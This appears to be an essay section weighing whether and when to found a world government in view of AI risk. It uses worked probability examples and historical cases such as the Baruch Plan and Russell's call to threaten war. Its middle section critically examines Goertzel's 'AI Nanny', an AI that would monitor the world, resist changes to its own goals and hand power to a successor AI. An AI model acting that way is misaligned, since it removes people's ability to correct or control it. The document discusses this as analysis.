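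Hanson does not want to rely on the old forms of competition either. He wrote on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in October 2026 that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

### Competition that a ruler permits

A world government could try to keep the benefits of rivalry without the wars. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, proposes federal principles for government on Earth and in space, partly to reduce the risk of totalitarianism.

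The gains from experiment could be large. Suppose the quality of an untested policy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A government that picks one policy for everyone gets 50 on average. If ten provinces each try a different policy, the best of the ten will average about 91, and the other provinces can then copy it. A world government could run better experiments than rival states do by assigning policies to provinces at random and requiring every province to publish its results.

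But someone has to decide what counts as success and whether to learn from it. In 1961 the Communist Party leader of Anhui, a Chinese province that had suffered a severe famine, let households farm their own plots. Harvests improved, but Mao turned against the experiment and ended it the next year, and the provincial leader lost his post. Anhui returned to household farming in the late 1970s, after Mao's death, and the national government then adopted it. Household farming was the better policy both times, but the government changed course only when its leaders were willing to learn from the results.

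Competition can also do harm when a ruler rewards the wrong thing. In 1958 Chinese officials competed to report record harvests. The state took grain from the villages based on these inflated figures, and tens of millions of people starved. If provinces compete to serve a harmful goal, the most successful province may do the most harm.

Provinces need some power over the central government to correct a ruler who does not want to learn. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, when it was still a territory. By 1919, when Congress approved a constitutional amendment to do the same nationwide, women had equal voting rights in about fifteen states. The experiment had changed who elected the national government, and members of Congress from those states needed women's votes.

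A world federation could give its provinces a similar role, but a ruler able to abolish that role would have the most reason to do so when it was most needed. Even free elections would work somewhat less well, because voters often judge their government by comparing it with those of other countries. Voters could still compare provinces on matters such as schools or taxes, but not on a policy that has to be the same everywhere, such as a worldwide ban on certain kinds of AI.

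## The case against rushing

Someone could believe that a world government will eventually cope with all of these problems and still think it would be a mistake to found one soon. Their argument would be:

1. People may be unable to undo a world government once they have founded it.
2. Nobody yet knows how to design a good one.
3. People can learn how to design a better one.
4. They can afford to spend time learning.
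5. So they should wait.

The first premise doesn't have to be certain, since even a modest chance of permanence makes a flaw in the design much more serious. The second is hard to dispute, because no state has ever governed all of humanity. As for the third, people could test a good deal on a smaller scale. For example, a city could try Hanson's prediction markets before anyone used them to govern the world. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, since AI may not leave much time.

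Hanson expects people to try a stronger world government fairly soon, because governments and companies have grown over the centuries and countries already coordinate more through treaties and the United Nations. He also expects the first attempt to end badly. Its leaders would probably take on too much and promise more than they could deliver, and people would feel less loyal to a government with no foreign enemies. He suspects large governments are already less efficient than small ones. Large countries should be more productive because they have bigger markets, but he sees no overall advantage, and he blames their governments.

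A failed attempt at world government might turn people against the idea. Hanson therefore advises anyone who wants one in the long run to work on better methods of governing first, because a later, better attempt would be more likely to last. He also worries that a harmful first attempt might survive, in which case people might never get to try again.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a good world government is worth 1, and a bad one and a catastrophe are both worth 0. Founding a government now has a 60% chance of producing a good design and ends all other risks, so it is worth 0.6. Waiting raises the chance of a good design to 80% but carries a 30% risk of catastrophe in the meantime. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, slightly less than founding now.

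An interim arrangement might do better than either. Suppose it cuts the risk of catastrophe to 10%, but has a 30% chance of becoming permanent, in which case it is no more likely to be good than a government founded now. Its value is

0.9 × (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.67.

This ranking is fragile, as a few changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | Found now | Wait | Interim |
|---|---|---|---|
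| None | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Waiting carries only a 10% risk | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Designs do not improve with time | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| The interim arrangement has an 80% chance of becoming permanent | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| The interim arrangement leaves a 20% risk | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| A bad government is worth 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| A bad government is worth −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

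With the other numbers unchanged, the interim arrangement is better than founding now if its chance of becoming permanent is below two-thirds. Simply waiting is best if its risk is below about 17%.

The last two rows matter most for the disagreement between people who fear tyranny and people who fear extinction. Someone who thinks a bad world government would still be much better than a catastrophe has good reason to found one now, while someone who agrees with Caplan that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction has a strong reason not to, even if they accept every probability in the example.

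### Arrangements that are meant to expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that every major new law or institution expire after a fixed period unless people renew it. The period could last 20 years, or until computers had done a certain amount of work. The second method makes sense if AI might bring decades of change in a single year, because 20 years would then be far too long. But someone would have to measure how much computing everyone was doing.

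Forethought proposes that the members of a multilateral AGI project bind themselves to renegotiate its terms after a set number of years, when they would have thought more about the problem and had AI to help them. In the meantime, they could leave some large questions open, such as what rights AIs should have and who may use the resources of space.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, is the main precedent. Its members adopted interim terms in 1964, began renegotiating them in 1969 and brought permanent terms into force in 1973. According to Forethought, the United States at first had 60.1% of the votes, though important decisions needed a larger majority. Its partners accepted the interim terms quickly because the United States had promised to renegotiate them. It kept that promise, and the permanent terms capped any member's vote on the governing board at 40%.

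However, the United States still needed its partners in 1973. Whoever controlled an AGI project with a monopoly and a decisive strategic advantage might not need partners, and so might have little reason to keep such a promise.

Temporary powers have a mixed record. In 2001 the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act. It later made 14 of them permanent, and the other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions. An expiry date does not work if the people in power can remove everyone who might insist on it. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, had a four-year limit, but by the time it came up for renewal Hitler had used his power to ban every other party, and a parliament of his supporters extended it.

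Even well-meaning officials might not want to let an interim world authority expire. Ending it would look reckless if the danger had not passed, and officials could cite the absence of a disaster as proof of its worth. Member states could make renewal harder by requiring a three-quarters vote, and could keep their own armies in case the authority refused to dissolve.

But an arrangement that is easy to end may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. If a stronger version of the interim arrangement cut the risk to 5% but had a 70% chance of becoming permanent, it would be worth about 0.63. A weaker version with a 20% risk and only a 10% chance of becoming permanent would be worth about 0.62. Both are slightly better than founding a government now, but neither is as good as the version in the original example, which depends on the rather optimistic assumption that an authority could be fairly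 strong and still fairly easy to dissolve.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a much more drastic interim arrangement. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch the whole world, control a huge number of robots and stop anyone from building technology that threatened its work. His argument has five premises:

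1. People can't realistically stop technology from advancing.
2. As it advances, small groups will be able to do more damage with less skill and money.
3. People will become less able to spot such dangers and prevent them.
4. This guardian would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that people could trust.
5. A permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable.

Because of the fifth premise, the Nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a period that Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. Until then it would strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would also avoid doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

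Goertzel concedes that setting up the AI Nanny would require a world government, "sort of". Either one party would install it without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. He thinks cooperation will become easier once leaders see how serious the risks are.

Goertzel does not worry that the Nanny would become a dictator for its own benefit. He argues that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI built to keep its goals would have no reason to turn selfish. This seems right if its makers specify those goals correctly, but Goertzel admits that they may not. He would tell the Nanny to consider thoughtful people's suggestions that it had misunderstood its instructions, but it might misunderstand that instruction too.

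*Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making such a guardian safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a superintelligence safe. If so, the fourth premise is false and the Nanny would save little time. Developments since 2011 mostly support their objection. Goertzel expected AGI to come from systems with explicitly written goals, and thought the task might be much harder if designers did not understand how their AI worked. Today's leading systems are neural networks that their developers understand poorly.

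The handover would also leave the world with a single ruler, since the Nanny would give its power to another AI rather than to people. It would first have to let someone build a more intelligent successor, and it would have to judge whether that successor was safe. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would hold back superintelligence "eternally". The two versions might differ by only a few lines of instructions, so whoever wrote them would have enormous power.

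### The danger of the attempt itself

Governments would have to agree to found a world government, or someone would have to force them, but the worked example treats it as something humanity can simply decide to do. If the attempt had even a 7% chance of setting off a catastrophic war, founding one now would be worth slightly less than waiting, because 0.93 × 0.6 is just under 0.56.

A belief that world government is inevitable could make such a war more likely. Wendt concedes that people might use this belief to justify "forcing history along", even by going to war with those who resist, and he cites Nazism and Bolshevism as examples of what faith in a historical destiny can lead to. He responds that this gives people more reason to act well. That may be true, but believing they will win in the end also makes it easier for leaders to excuse what they do on the way.

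Wendt draws a gentler lesson, that governments should take part in international institutions now and "get the best deal" they can. This is sensible if a world state is coming fairly soon, but otherwise a country that follows his advice might give up some of its independence for nothing.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States tried to put atomic energy under international control while it was still the only country with the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a proposal that would normally have looked naive became official policy within a year of Hiroshima.

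The first detailed version, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write, would have given a United Nations authority ownership of the world's uranium and a monopoly on dangerous atomic work. The authority would have spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain too much if the scheme broke down. The financier Bernard Baruch then made the plan harsher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the end.

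The Soviet Union replied by proposing a treaty under which all countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was in effect a veto.

The Americans drew up the Baruch Plan in only a few months, and Baruch rewrote it partly out of vanity, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. But Zaidi and Dafoe think more careful policymaking would probably not have saved it. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival, and Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb.

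Many American leaders were also too sure that their nuclear monopoly would last for years, so they saw little need for real concessions. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. This history supports acting early, because the United States had far less to offer once it lost its monopoly.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, a later and more modest attempt, has lasted since 1957, and Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the Baruch Plan with a legacy in nuclear safeguards. This fits Hanson's advice fairly well, except that the agency succeeded by giving up the original aim of taking the bomb away from the great powers.

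Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing firm lessons from a single case. They also explain why AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, its accident risks are harder to see, and there is no obvious point at which more of it stops bringing a strategic advantage. By contrast, a country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate gains much less from building more.

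### Russell's call to threaten war

Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for opposing the First World War, thought the American monopoly offered a brief chance to create a world government. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, published twelve days after Hiroshima, Russell (1945) hoped that the next world war would leave one power strong enough to keep the peace everywhere. By October he had a plan that did not depend on that war. The United States would lead an alliance armed with the most modern weapons and press the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after time to consider, Russell thought war would be justified, and he added that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find".

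Russell later denied that he had ever supported a preventive war. Blitz (2002) largely defends him in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, arguing that Russell wanted to threaten war in order to prevent it, and that the Soviet Union could have avoided an attack by accepting international control of atomic energy. Perkins (1994) also stresses that Russell's call for war depended on what the Soviet Union did. By contrast, the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly asked why the United States should not bomb the Soviet Union that day.

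The distinction is real, but it matters less if the person making the threat expects it to fail. In a May 1948 letter held in the Russell Archives, Russell wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He thought the war would be worthwhile anyway, because "world government must be established". Blitz maintains that the likelihood of war does not settle whether a threat is justified. But recommending a threat that one expects to end in war is very close to recommending the war.

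Russell was a humane man, and he could have reached this position by simple arithmetic. Suppose a war in 1948 would have killed 20 million people, while a later war with hydrogen bombs would have killed 500 million. Anyone sure that the later war would come would prefer the earlier one, and even a 4% chance of the later war would make the expected deaths equal. But the calculation depends on three doubtful assumptions: that the first war would be short, that a lasting world government would follow it, and that nothing else could prevent the second. Zaidi and Dafoe think that an American attack would probably have led the Soviet Union to occupy Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year.

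Russell also overestimated how urgent the problem was. In a report of March 1947, *Britain Would Be Battleground in Atom Warfare*, he said that people had to accept a new form of political and military organisation within a few years or expect worldwide disaster. He thought that allowing twenty years for this was extremely optimistic. By 1967 there had been neither a world government nor a nuclear war.

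This is some evidence against him, though luck may have played a large part. Suppose that in 1947 someone thought two views were equally likely, one putting the chance of disaster within twenty years at 90% and the other at 10%. After twenty years without a disaster, they should have been only 10% confident in the first view.

Others proposed less dangerous policies at the time. Albert Einstein wanted to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it refused, to start without it and keep the invitation open. The American diplomat George Kennan advised patient containment and warned that public threats could make it impossible for Soviet leaders to give way without losing face. Blitz regrets that Russell never answered Kennan, but is more sympathetic to Russell's disagreement with Einstein, because a world government without the Soviet Union would have left the main obstacle to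 peace in place.

A country with a short lead in AI could reason as Russell did. It might decide that it had a few months to unite the world by force before a rival caught up. The rival could follow the same reasoning and attack first.

### The case for moving quickly

People who want to act soon can reply that each year of waiting carries a risk of catastrophe. Another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good design by a larger percentage than that risk. Suppose the chance rises by one percentage point a year, from 60% to 80% over twenty years. The first year's gain is then about 1.7% of the starting chance. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 1%, waiting the full twenty years gives about a 65% chance of both avoiding catastrophe and getting a good design, compared with 60% for founding a world government now. If the annual risk is 2%, waiting gives only about a 53% chance.

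Fast AI progress makes this worse. If AGI is two years away, people may have time to improve the design by only two percentage points rather than twenty. AI might help them learn faster, but it could also raise the risk. The people who control it may also have little desire to design a government that would take it from them.

The first AGI project might also become a world government by default while others are still studying how to design one. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this during the wait in the original example, and that such a government has only a 30% chance of being good. Waiting would then be worth 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.39. Forethought expects that if a private company is about to build AGI first, its government will hurriedly take over the project without involving other countries. Delaying a carefully planned international project could therefore lead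 to a rushed national one.

Countries that supply the chip industry could also lose bargaining power by waiting. If they negotiate now, they might get binding guarantees that nobody would need to offer them later.

Finally, a calm moment for founding a world government may never come. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical proposals gain support when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But crises also lead people to accept powers they would normally refuse, and the support may soon fade. Governments can partly avoid this problem by preparing before a crisis. Officials from the main Allied powers, for example, drafted much of the United Nations Charter in 1944, before the war ended.

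These are good reasons to prepare quickly and to want some protection in the meantime. They justify founding a permanent government only if no temporary arrangement could provide that protection.

### Limiting AI in a hurry

Governments can limit AI quickly without founding a world government, and the people who called for a slower pace in 2026 were mostly asking for such limits. Governments can lift a limit that proves unnecessary. Delaying AI has drawbacks, but a needless five-year limit is much less dangerous than a bad world government that never ends.

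Slowing AI would also make it safer to wait before founding anything permanent. If slowing AI cut the annual risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1% in the example above, waiting twenty years would be better than founding a government now.

Forethought suggests several ways to slow down. Governments could require safety tests for any AI that does AI research, keep human decisions essential to that research, or agree to cap the number of chips or power stations they build each year. The United States could limit its new power stations first and see whether China did the same. Forethought thinks both governments might want a slowdown, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten the position of whoever was in charge. It also accepts that a country might break its word and get far ahead before anyone noticed.

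A limit could also lead to the sort of authority its supporters wanted to avoid creating in a hurry. Existing governments could end the limit fairly easily if they enforced it with their own inspectors and it lapsed after five years unless renewed. But a new armed agency able to overrule the United States and China might be as hard to abolish as a world government.
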